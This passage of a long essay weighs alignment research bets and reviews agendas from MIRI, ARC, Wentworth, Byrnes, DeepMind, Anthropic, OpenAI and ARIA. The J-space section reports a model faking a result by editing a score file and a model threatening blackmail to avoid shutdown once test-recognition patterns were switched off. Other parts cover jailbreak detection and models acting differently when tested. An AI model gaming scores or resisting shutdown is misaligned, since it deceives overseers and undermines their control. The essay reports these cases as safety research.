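Citations are a poor proxy for reduced risk. A safety method with few citations could prevent an accident because one leading developer adopted it, and a popular benchmark could be cited thousands of times without preventing any. Citation counts also have no upper limit, whereas the most a project can do is remove the whole risk. If the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, a result that halves it is worth 10 percentage points, and a complete solution is worth only twice as much. Small results can still be worth far less than large ones, but the largest successes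 in alignment cannot differ in value as much as the most-cited papers differ in citations.

Alignment research can also do harm. Franzoni and Stephan observe that strict losses are rare in science, where a failed project usually leaves knowledge much as it was. But a better understanding of neural networks could help developers build more capable systems before anyone can control them. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) also warns that naive attempts to advance AI safety can backfire.

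If the long shot in the two-project example also has a 2% chance of an outcome worth −100, its expected value falls from 5 to 3. At a 2.6% chance, it falls to 2.4, the same as the incremental project's. Incremental work can do harm too, since a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful and may speed up their deployment. A researcher comparing the two projects should subtract the expected harm from both, and should not assume that it is small for a result powerful enough to change the field.

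### Christiano's estimate for ARC

Christiano has estimated how much ARC's work will reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. He believes that success would cut the risk by a lot, and that doing the work now makes success significantly more likely. After adding some smaller ways in which the work could help, he estimates that ARC's next few years will reduce the risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

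He gives only the totals for the remaining steps. One set of factors that would produce the same result is:

20% takeover risk × 10% chance of success × 50% of the risk removed × 40% credit for present work = 0.4 percentage points

The 50% and the 40% are illustrative and do not come from Christiano. A 40% credit means that the chance of success would be 10% with ARC's present work and 6% without it, because other people, or ARC itself later, might still solve the problem. The illustration also assigns all 0.4 points to the main goal, although Christiano's total includes the smaller benefits.

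The next table changes one factor at a time. The ranges are invented too, and are wide because the factors are hard to know.

| Factor | Starting value | Range | Resulting cut in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 1% to 20% | 0.04 to 0.80 |
| Credit for present work | 40% | 10% to 80% | 0.10 to 0.80 |
| Takeover risk beforehand | 20% | 5% to 40% | 0.10 to 0.80 |
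| Share of the risk that a success removes | 50% | 25% to 90% | 0.20 to 0.72 |

Halving any one of the factors halves the result, so the factor with the widest range in proportion to its size matters most. Here that is the chance of success, which changes the result twentyfold. The share of the risk removed matters least, because it cannot exceed 100%. The takeover risk beforehand affects the value of alignment research as a whole, but not the ranking of projects that would each remove a fixed share of that risk.

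The chance of success is so uncertain partly because it is itself the product of several chances. ARC's two assumptions, that explanations exist and that an automated search can find them without too much computation, must both hold. If their chances are 90% and 40% (again, invented figures), everything else has to go right about 28% of the time to give Christiano's 10%. The rest includes extending the method to models trained on real-world data, making predictions as good as ARC wants, and finishing in time. If everything else goes right only 10% of the time, the overall chance is 3.6%.

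How much risk a success would remove depends on where the risk comes from. ARC's method would help most if existing methods break down, and less if developers apply adequate methods badly, since they might apply a new one just as badly.

Even by a favourable estimate of this kind, one organisation reduces the risk only slightly. Christiano argues that the gamble is worth taking because, if every safety project with similar resources were equally promising, some would pay off and the risk would fall greatly. Fifty projects that each cut the remaining risk by 2% on average would lower it from 20% to about 7%.

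An incremental project of the same cost can match ARC's 0.4 points with a much smaller success. If it has an 80% chance of succeeding, and 40% of the credit again goes to the present work, its success has to cut the risk by 1.25 points, compared with 10 points for ARC's. If ARC's chance of success is really 2%, the incremental project needs to cut the risk by 0.25 points.

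## Checking the record of theory-led alignment agendas

Christiano's 10% is a judgement about a programme that is still running. One way to check it is to look at how similar agendas have turned out. In a theory-led agenda, researchers start from mathematics or a theory of how minds work, and expect to apply the results to real AI systems later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ARC, John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes have each pursued such an agenda for several years. None of the four has yet produced a method that makes a powerful AI system safe.

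An agenda in that position may be refuted, abandoned or unfinished. Someone refutes it by showing that one of its central assumptions is false, and other researchers then know to avoid it. Researchers abandon it when they stop working on it without refuting it, perhaps because they have run out of time or hope. The idea may still be right, and someone else could take it up. An agenda is unfinished while people are still working on it, and isn't yet a success or a failure. Nobody has refuted any of the four. MIRI abandoned its largest project, and the other work is unfinished.

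### MIRI's agent foundations

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, believing that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this belief was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it focused on agent foundations.

The aim of this work, Soares explained in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), was "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI did not expect the work to yield a design for a safe AI system. Soares's example of deconfusion was infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not say coherently what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can learn concepts that remove the puzzle. He thought people were just as confused about what it means to aim a powerful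 AI system at a goal, and he wanted to clear this up before anyone built such a system.

One source of confusion is that standard theories treat an agent as separate from its environment, as a chess player is separate from the board, while a real AI system is part of the world it reasons about. It is also smaller than that world, has to reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against each other. MIRI called this problem embedded agency.

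Logical induction, one of the best-known results, deals with a reasoner that lacks the computing power to work out everything that follows from what it knows. A person might give a 10% chance that the trillionth digit of pi is 7, although the digit is fixed. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 100%. A logical inductor sets its probabilities like prices in a betting market, so that no efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Soares called the result an interesting hint about how real systems might reason, but conceded that it was not a full answer.

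MIRI also worked on decision theory and wrote early statements of the corrigibility problem, which is how to build a system that lets its operators correct it or shut it down. Other researchers still use the term. For example, Arb Research labels 2025 projects by the classic problems they address, including corrigibility.

MIRI (2024) announced in June 2024 that its agent foundations team would leave and continue as independent researchers. MIRI ended its support after about eleven years because Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more doubtful that the work would produce significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. MIRI did not claim that the mathematics was wrong, and the research continues elsewhere.

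### The research push of 2017

In 2017 MIRI began a second, more engineering-heavy programme alongside agent foundations. It wanted to replace gradient descent, the method developers use to train modern neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted the replacement to apply as broadly and to be transparent and easy to align from the start, but was not trying to match gradient descent on speed or ease of use. Engineers built software to test the ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell.

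MIRI aimed to hire ten research staff in 2018 and 2019. According to its *2018 in Review* (2019), it had added three by May 2019 and expected six to eight by the end of that year. MIRI as a whole spent just over $7.4 million in 2020, including the cost of moving staff during the pandemic, so the push cost less than that per year.

Soares wrote in November 2018 that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to fail soon. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he reported that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. They had lost hope partly because progress was too slow for the time they thought was left. Some staff stayed to try to rescue the work, and many, including Soares, still had some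 hope in the theory.

By Soares's account, the push was abandoned, but a flaw in the theory is only one of his three possible explanations. Outsiders cannot rule any of them out, because MIRI kept the technical work private by default for fear of speeding up dangerous AI. The secrecy also left other researchers little to build on. Among MIRI's public work in 2020, the results it found most interesting came from programmes running alongside the push. One was infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. Arb Research still listed Kosoy's programme as active in 2025.

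### MIRI's turn to policy

After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI made policy and public communication its main work in 2023. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Some of its staff had been more impressed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than they expected, and so thought there was less time for research. The public and policymakers had also been more receptive to warnings than MIRI expected. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but rated every other plan it knew of lower.

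Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted more technical work that could support safety standards. A reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter objected to the departure of the agent foundations team for a different reason, arguing that the point of a pause is to use the extra time, so an organisation campaigning for one should want the research to continue. Soares and Yudkowsky believe that people should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the resulting smarter humans. The reader anticipated this view and argued that those people would also benefit from earlier work.

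### ARC's route from hidden knowledge to explanations

ARC began in 2021 with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem in Wentworth's example of the tampered sensors. Suppose developers train a system to answer questions about a guarded room, rewarding it when its answers match what human reviewers believe. The system could learn to report its own information about the room, or to predict what the reviewers would believe. Both strategies earn the same reward whenever the reviewers are right. The strategies differ when someone has tampered with the cameras, but the developers have no correct answers to train on in those cases. ARC wanted a training method that would produce the honest strategy even in the worst case, and the problem is still open.

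ARC then turned to explaining how networks produce their outputs. If developers could explain why the cameras show an undisturbed room on ordinary days, they could raise an alarm when the same picture had a different cause. Explanations could also help with very rare failures. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) summarises a talk that used the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests will miss the failure 99.9% of the time, yet it could become common once conditions change. Hilton's team has tried ways of estimating such probabilities on small language models with one to four layers.

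In 2025 ARC adopted the more specific goal of predicting a network's outputs more efficiently than by running it on random inputs (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). ARC believes this is always possible in principle. *AlgZoo* states ARC's conjecture that, for any computing budget, there is a way of analysing a network that, given suitable advice, has a mean squared error no larger than that of random sampling.

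A single artificial neuron shows the difference between the two methods. Suppose it outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, and the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. Averaging the outputs for 1,000 sampled inputs estimates the mean output with a typical error of about 0.018, and halving that error takes four times as many samples. Calculus gives the exact mean, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, without running the neuron.

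In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* extended this kind of calculation to whole networks with many neurons in each layer and random, untrained weights. The method works out the statistics of each layer's values from those of the layer before. This is feasible because each neuron in a wide layer adds up many small contributions, so its values are close to normally distributed and a few statistics describe them well. For wide networks, the estimates are more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice.

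An untrained network has not learned anything, so it has none of the behaviours that worry safety researchers. ARC compares the result for untrained networks to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The next step would be to keep the estimates accurate as training changes the network, which ARC expects to be much harder. It has made some progress on trained networks with two layers.

ARC's plan, as Christiano restated it in 2026, makes two assumptions, and the riskier one is that an automated search can find the explanations. He draws some hope from the history of mathematics, in which people found thousands of surprising regularities and could reliably explain them, all by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complex behaviours, so he hopes it can find their explanations too. The result on random networks is little evidence for this, because ARC designed one method for a whole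 class of networks. ARC has yet to show that an automated search can explain a particular trained network.

Other people have begun to use the work. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposed a class of networks with nearly independent outputs as a candidate for testing one of ARC's conjectures about the limits of interpretability. ARC has also opened a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its algorithm for random networks.

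ARC's agenda is unfinished, and its goal has changed. ARC considers the current goal more concrete than its earlier ones and more directly tied to useful applications. But that goal is far from the problem of finding out what a model knows, and a solution for untrained networks would not solve that problem unless the harder step of extending it to trained networks also succeeds.

### Wentworth's natural abstractions

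Wentworth hopes to find an AI system's own concept of something people want and make that concept the system's goal. This requires knowing which parts of a network stand for which concepts. Wentworth argues in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) that interpretability researchers usually guess, by assuming that single neurons or other convenient pieces are the units of meaning. He would rather discover the units, and he expects this to be possible because many different minds, human or artificial, should learn the same concepts from the same world.

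His main example is a box of gas. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their positions and speeds, so after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box are useful for prediction. A human and a superintelligence would therefore both have to describe the gas with these quantities.

Wentworth and David Lorell developed a mathematical version of this idea, which they call a natural latent. It has to satisfy two conditions, and a coin's unknown bias meets both. Suppose someone tosses the coin 2,000 times and splits the record in half.

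- Either half alone reveals the bias, to within about 1.6 percentage points.
- For someone who already knows the bias, one half gives no further help in predicting the other.

When both conditions hold, the latent captures all the information that the separate parts share. So if two observers each find such a latent, their latents should be nearly the same, even if their minds work differently.

The yearly updates record progress on the theory and repeated trouble applying it. In late 2023 and early 2024, the pair spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that would change natural latents inside an image-generating network. It did not work well and they learned little from the failure, so they later called the project a major mistake. They also spent several weeks on fluid mechanics without notable results. At the end of 2024, Wentworth was still pleased with how much two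 people had achieved, but the pair had estimated that they needed to be three or four times as productive to be on track.

Wentworth wrote in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) that the main aim was now to find the next major idea, and that it was not yet clear what that idea would look like. Natural latents help identify which quantities belong in a high-level description, but they give much less guidance on how a mind should represent those quantities or what laws connect them.

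Commenters on that update disagreed about how much of the problem the pair had solved. One thought they had built a general theory from too few examples, and that concepts such as love and humour depend on the kind of mind that holds them. If so, a system with a different architecture might not form them on its own. Another compared the search for a formula for good concepts to the search for a formula for a strong economy. He guessed at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much as the pair to the understanding of concepts, though he could be persuaded the number was nearer 1,000. He also argued that a mind's values are spread throughout it, so no small edit could give it a new goal. A third replied that people can easily plan for goals they don't hold, which suggests that planning ability can be redirected to a new goal. The second commenter agreed that this works for about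 ten minutes of thought, but doubted that an edit could keep a person pursuing one goal for decades.

These objections all concern whether the theory will extend to cases it has not yet reached, so none of them refutes the agenda. The agenda's clearest product so far is the mathematics of natural latents. Arb Research lists a few other researchers working on related theories of concepts.

### Byrnes and brain-like AI

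Byrnes is preparing for a kind of AI that does not exist yet. He believes that human intelligence comes mainly from one large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, that this algorithm is more powerful than today's language models, and that someone will eventually reproduce it. The developers will then have to write a reward function, the part of the program that scores what happens and so shapes the system's goals. Byrnes expects the usual trial and error to become catastrophically dangerous once the system is capable enough, so he wants those developers to find a usable answer already in the literature.

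Byrnes has had two broad plans since at least 2022. In the first, developers would give the system a desire they approve of and hope that it survives as the system learns new concepts and gains new options. In the second, they would work out how the brain produces compassion and the wish to follow norms, and build something similar into the reward function. Some humans turn out wise and kind, which suggests that the second plan could work. But Byrnes worries that social instincts may have good effects only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives among others of roughly equal power.

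Byrnes has written about the subject since 2019, at first as a hobby, and the Astera Institute has funded him since August 2022. By the end of 2024 he had a sketch of how human social instincts might work, which he regarded as huge progress. He spent 2025 trying to apply it to alignment and compared this to wading through waist-deep mud. In neuroscience he could check his ideas against plenty of experimental results, but nobody can experiment on a brain-like AI that has not been built. He still thought both plans had severe problems, and he had no better ones.

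By his own account, he made progress, mainly in understanding how a system trained on rewards could avoid becoming a ruthless optimiser. He also turned his 15-part introduction to the subject into a 200-page preprint, after several people told him they wanted to cite it but could not cite blog posts. His aim for 2026 was to make progress towards either a solution or a proof that none exists. Such a proof would be worth having even though it would refute the agenda.

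The agenda is unfinished, and its value depends on what kind of AI arrives. Byrnes guesses that language models will level off before they reach human-level general intelligence, though he admits that they had not levelled off by the end of 2025. If he is wrong, his reward functions may be of little use for the first dangerous systems. He replies that nobody knows which kind of system will come first, and that far fewer people are preparing for the kind he works on.

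### Good bets that lost, or poor bets from the start

The argument over whether such bets were wise has centred on MIRI. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said that in his personal opinion agent foundations had been a "slam dunk". He also called the failed research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, "absolutely the right bet" even though it produced essentially nothing, because it was a speculative idea with a chance of being amazing. Bets with low odds usually lose, so the failure alone does not show that this one was a mistake. To judge it, an outsider would need to know what odds MIRI gave it at the start. The employee said that MIRI's internal estimates tend to be fairly accurate, but gave no figures.

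Critics in the same discussion thought MIRI's record should lower people's confidence in it. One quoted a book review by Clara Collier, who wrote that Yudkowsky had doubted neural networks for years and kept the same conclusions after they succeeded. The employee answered that the type of AI had never been crucial to the argument, since any sufficiently powerful system would be very hard to make safe, and networks nobody understands are harder still.

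That answer defends MIRI's warnings better than it defends the 2017 push. For the push to succeed, MIRI had to invent a replacement for gradient descent, and the first developers of very capable AI then had to use it, even if it was slower and less convenient. To use made-up figures, if MIRI had a 20% chance of inventing the replacement and developers then had a 5% chance of adopting it, the push had a 1% chance of succeeding. Someone who expected deep learning to stall, or governments to require transparent systems, would have put the chance of adoption much higher.

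A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy drew a more hopeful lesson. He guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the core problem, and many of them shared the same basic concepts. He compared them to physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed absolute rest existed. If the failures came from a shared assumption, they are weak evidence about what people with different assumptions could do.

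The record is too short to show how likely such projects are to succeed. Suppose a researcher thinks a 10% success rate and a 2% success rate are equally likely for projects of this kind. Only the 2017 push has clearly ended, and one failure should raise the researcher's confidence in the lower rate from 50% to 52%. If four independent projects had all failed, it would rise only to 58%.

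## Checking the record of interpretability and large funded programmes

The theory-led agendas employed few people, and experiments could rarely contradict them. Larger efforts have left more evidence to check. Many researchers tried to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and compared their main tool with simpler ones. OpenAI gave a team four years to work out how to align superintelligence, and a British government agency set out to back AI systems with mathematical proofs.

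### Splitting a network's activity into features

Complete reverse-engineering would let people explain everything a neural network computes, as a programmer can explain a program line by line. Researchers first have to find the right units to analyse. Each layer of a language model turns a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, but a single activation usually helps to represent many unrelated concepts.

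In 2023 the sparse autoencoder became the most popular tool for separating these concepts. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations, x, from a large stock of features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each f is that pattern's current strength. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises using many features, so nearly every f is zero for any given word. One autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 model has about 131,000 features, of which about 114 are active at a time. Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it, such as mentions of living rooms.

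Nobody has a list of a network's true concepts to check an autoencoder's features against, so most early studies measured how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the network's activations with a given number of active features. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and later decided that it had learned little from this measure, because nobody could say what a smaller but still substantial error meant.

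### Two comparisons with simpler methods

Researchers then tested whether the features helped with probing, a task that already had good methods. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts something about the text, such as whether a user intends harm. An ordinary linear probe uses a weighted sum of all the activations, while a sparse probe uses only a few autoencoder features. The researchers expected sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar data because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

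Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on 4,046 examples to recognise harmful requests. They tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other datasets, some with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards. The tests also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous prompt in capital letters.

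The researchers scored each probe by how often it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A single-feature probe could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

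The autoencoders lost information, which was part of the problem. When the researchers trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, the score fell by less than 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar data.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. They imagined a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and uses it on new data. With plenty of training data, this practitioner would have picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and would have done slightly worse on average than someone who had no sparse probes to choose from. Sparse probes gave no meaningful gain when examples were scarce or one class was rare. On average, they also did worse than ordinary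 probes when some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data.

The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both. Smith and colleagues also came to doubt their own test, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If it isn't, even a perfect autoencoder might perform worse than a linear probe.

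The features did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. Fixing the flaw before the comparison probably helped the linear probe as well. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could expose similar flaws.

The experiments contradicted a specific prediction about sparse autoencoders and made it less likely that the tool had found the units a network uses. They did not test whether another tool could find those units.

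### Google DeepMind's change of course

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that the team would work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and measure its progress on tasks possible with today's models.

The autoencoder results were one reason, but the team had also met other obstacles. Larger autoencoders kept finding new concepts in what had looked like error, and the remaining error showed no sign of going away. When a researcher disables one component of a network, other components compensate, which hides what the disabled one did. Current systems also write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps, so even a full account of how a network produces one word would explain only a small part of their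 behaviour.

The team thinks networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. They attribute the field's successes to the legible part and see little progress on the rest.

Its main example of useful partial understanding came from Anthropic's alignment tests, where the rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the measured rate rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features did no better than this single direction, despite years of work on them.

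Google DeepMind acknowledges that the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team does not think this happened.

The team abandoned complete reverse-engineering, but it could not rule out that the goal would be achievable with more time and money, and it thought some people should continue. Its decision also depended on timing, because the team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and especially values work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five. Researchers who expect AGI much later have less reason to make the same choice.

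### Replies from defenders of ambitious research

Within days, Leo Gao published his case for the ambitious aim, *An ambitious vision for interpretability*. He argued that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working on a new kind of model. He expects many pragmatic methods to break at some point, and thinks their users are hoping they will last long enough.

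Gao also denied that ambitious work lacks feedback. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest measures of understanding that researchers can devise, so they can start with weaker measures and move to stricter ones as techniques improve. For example, his team checks a proposed circuit by fixing every component outside it at that component's average value. Earlier researchers averaged over text from the task being studied, which could leave useful information about the task in the supposedly disabled components. Gao's team averages over the whole range of training text, which makes the test somewhat stricter.

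His next large milestone would be an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. He concedes that his team's current approach cannot scale to the largest models, but hopes that patterns found in small networks will show researchers how to explain bigger ones. The results so far cannot show whether he is right, because DeepMind's doubts are mostly about the larger models.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to how the DeepMind team chose its problems. In a comment on its essay, he argued that people can rarely foresee how an important breakthrough will be useful. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, let alone before he had invented it. Ngo feared that anyone who demands a route to impact within ten years will avoid such work.

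The Newton example was chosen in hindsight, though, and leaves out the curious people who found nothing. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce more of the greatest discoveries, but argues that recognising a great idea is harder than persisting with one, and that researchers more often persist too long than give up too soon.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps, which can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Ngo then clarified his view by distinguishing engineering, which tries to make models better aligned without a deep explanation, from science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He thinks engineering might reduce the risk, but only with luck, and can easily do harm. He considers mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations almost the only parts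 of AI safety that are robustly good.

Ngo also puts the chance of a catastrophe below 50%, which Shah found hard to reconcile with Ngo's low opinion of engineering. Shah assumes that the chance of a good outcome follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and steepest in the middle. If that chance is p, the slope of the curve is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 5%. The same small improvement therefore helps about five times as much at 50% as at 5%.

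Shah allowed for exceptions, such as a world in which people cannot tell improvements from harmful changes. Ngo's view is close to that exception, since he is unsure whether most engineering work helps or hurts. Their disagreement is more about whether people can recognise a safety improvement without a deep explanation of it than about interpretability.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later critique, objected to scoring research by whether it beats methods that ignore a network's internals. If researchers must always pass this test, the work that survives will be whatever passes it, even if it explains little.

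### Anthropic's J-space

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a result that both sides could cite. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from a neuroscience theory that the brain does most of its work unconsciously, while a small shared workspace holds the information a person can report and reason with. The researchers looked for something similar in a language model by searching for activity that makes the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later.

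For an intermediate layer with activations h, they calculated a matrix of derivatives:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h_final stands for the last layer's activations at the same word or a later one. J therefore shows how a small change in the intermediate layer tends to change h_final. Averaging over many positions in 1,000 texts removes effects peculiar to one context. The model's last step turns h_final into a score for every word in its vocabulary, so multiplying h by J and then applying that step gives a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns behind these words the J-space.

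Changing J-space patterns changes the model's answers. When researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the J-space, though not in the question or the answer. After they replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the model answered 6 instead of 8. When they removed the most active J-space patterns throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

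Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also describes uses in safety testing. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model faked an improvement by editing a score file, and the word "manipulation" appeared in its J-space as it typed the false figures. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model never threatened blackmail, but its J-space contained the words "fake" and "fictional". When researchers switched those patterns off, it sometimes threatened blackmail. As in the earlier experiment with Sonnet 4.5, the intervention might have changed more than the model's recognition of a test.

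The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The method finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, its readings are mostly unusable in the first third of the layers, and nobody knows what determines which concepts enter the J-space. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains independent views given at Anthropic's invitation. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, called the discovery an important step towards interpretability. Nanda reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights.

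The discovery supports Ngo's point, because it came from a broad scientific question and turned out to have practical uses. It also fits the DeepMind team's view that researchers can understand and use part of a network while most of its computation remains unexplained. It is a reason not to judge interpretability by the autoencoder results alone, but it does not bring a complete explanation much closer.

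### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI gave a team four years to learn how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) named Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike as the team's leaders. Leike put the deadline at mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team planned to start by building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, a strategy Carlsmith later examined.

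OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The promise didn't cover computing power acquired later, so if the company's total had grown tenfold, the promised amount would have been 2% of the new total. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and acknowledged that it might fail.

The team's best-known paper was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues. People will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so the researchers tested a present-day equivalent, in which a weak model supervises a strong one. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. They then measured how much of the gap in normal performance between the two models the larger one recovered. For example, if the small model scores 60%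 and the large model scores 90% when trained on correct labels, a large model that scores 75% when trained on the small model's labels has recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, with an added incentive to favour its own confident answers. The method worked less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The experiment is also an imperfect model of the real problem, because GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks, and no such text exists for superhuman abilities. Members of the team, including Gao, also trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4.

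OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety at OpenAI had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never gave the team the promised share of computing power, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. Those sources were anonymous, but their account agrees with Leike's.

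The team lasted about ten months, roughly a fifth of its planned time, so its end is poor evidence about whether the research plan could have worked. It is much better evidence that a company may not keep a public promise of resources if its priorities change. Leike moved to Anthropic, where researchers kept working on automated alignment research.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund high-risk research, wanted AI systems with mathematical assurances of safety. In its Safeguarded AI programme, people would describe mathematically how a system's surroundings work and which outcomes are unacceptable. An AI system would then propose a way to control something like a power grid, along with a proof that, under that description, the proposal avoids those outcomes. A small, trusted program would check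 each step of the proof.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people need not trust the AI system that wrote it. But the protection a proof offers depends on the description being accurate. If the description assumes that sensors report accurately, the proof offers no protection when someone tampers with them.

The programme planned to build the mathematical tools and to develop specialised AI that could use them. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a machine-learning team to develop the AI, but stopped the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading general models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that ARIA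 would probably have rejected every applicant.

The team's contribution had lost much of its value, although the technical idea had not failed. Suppose the machine-learning work had a 30% chance of a result worth 10 units. Its expected value is 3 if nobody else would have achieved the result, but only 0.3 if there is a 90% chance that general models will supply the same ability in time. A general model could still be used even if nobody fully trusts it, because a separate program checks the proofs.

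ARIA redirected its investment towards the tools, which it now wanted to be useful for checking software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents as well as physical systems. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof of its security, which would protect infrastructure such as water systems and air traffic control. ARIA also planned to release the tools openly so that AI companies could train models to write code with proofs. At the start of 2026, the programme still had to build this broader toolkit, had no specialised AI team, and had not yet shown that the tools could secure a real network.

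### Comparing the outcomes

None of these projects has reached its main goal, and neither have the theory-led agendas, but they fell short for different reasons.

| Project | Main goal | Years | Outcome so far | By-products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agent foundations | Understand what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal | 2013–2024 at MIRI | MIRI ended its support; others continue | Logical induction; early work on corrigibility |
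| MIRI's research push | Replace gradient descent with a method that is easier to align | 2017–2020 | Abandoned as a main effort | Few public results |
| ARC | First, get AI systems to report what they know; now, explain and predict a network's behaviour | Since 2021 | Unfinished | Better estimates for random networks; test problems for interpretability |
| Wentworth's natural abstractions | Find an AI system's own concepts and aim it at the right one | Since about 2021 | Unfinished | Mathematics of natural latents |
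| Byrnes's brain-like AI | Design a safe reward function for a future kind of AI | Since 2019 | Unfinished | A theory of human social instincts; a long introduction to the subject |
| Complete reverse-engineering | Explain everything a neural network computes | To 2025 at Google DeepMind | The DeepMind team abandoned it; Gao and others continue | Probes, steering and other tools for auditing models |
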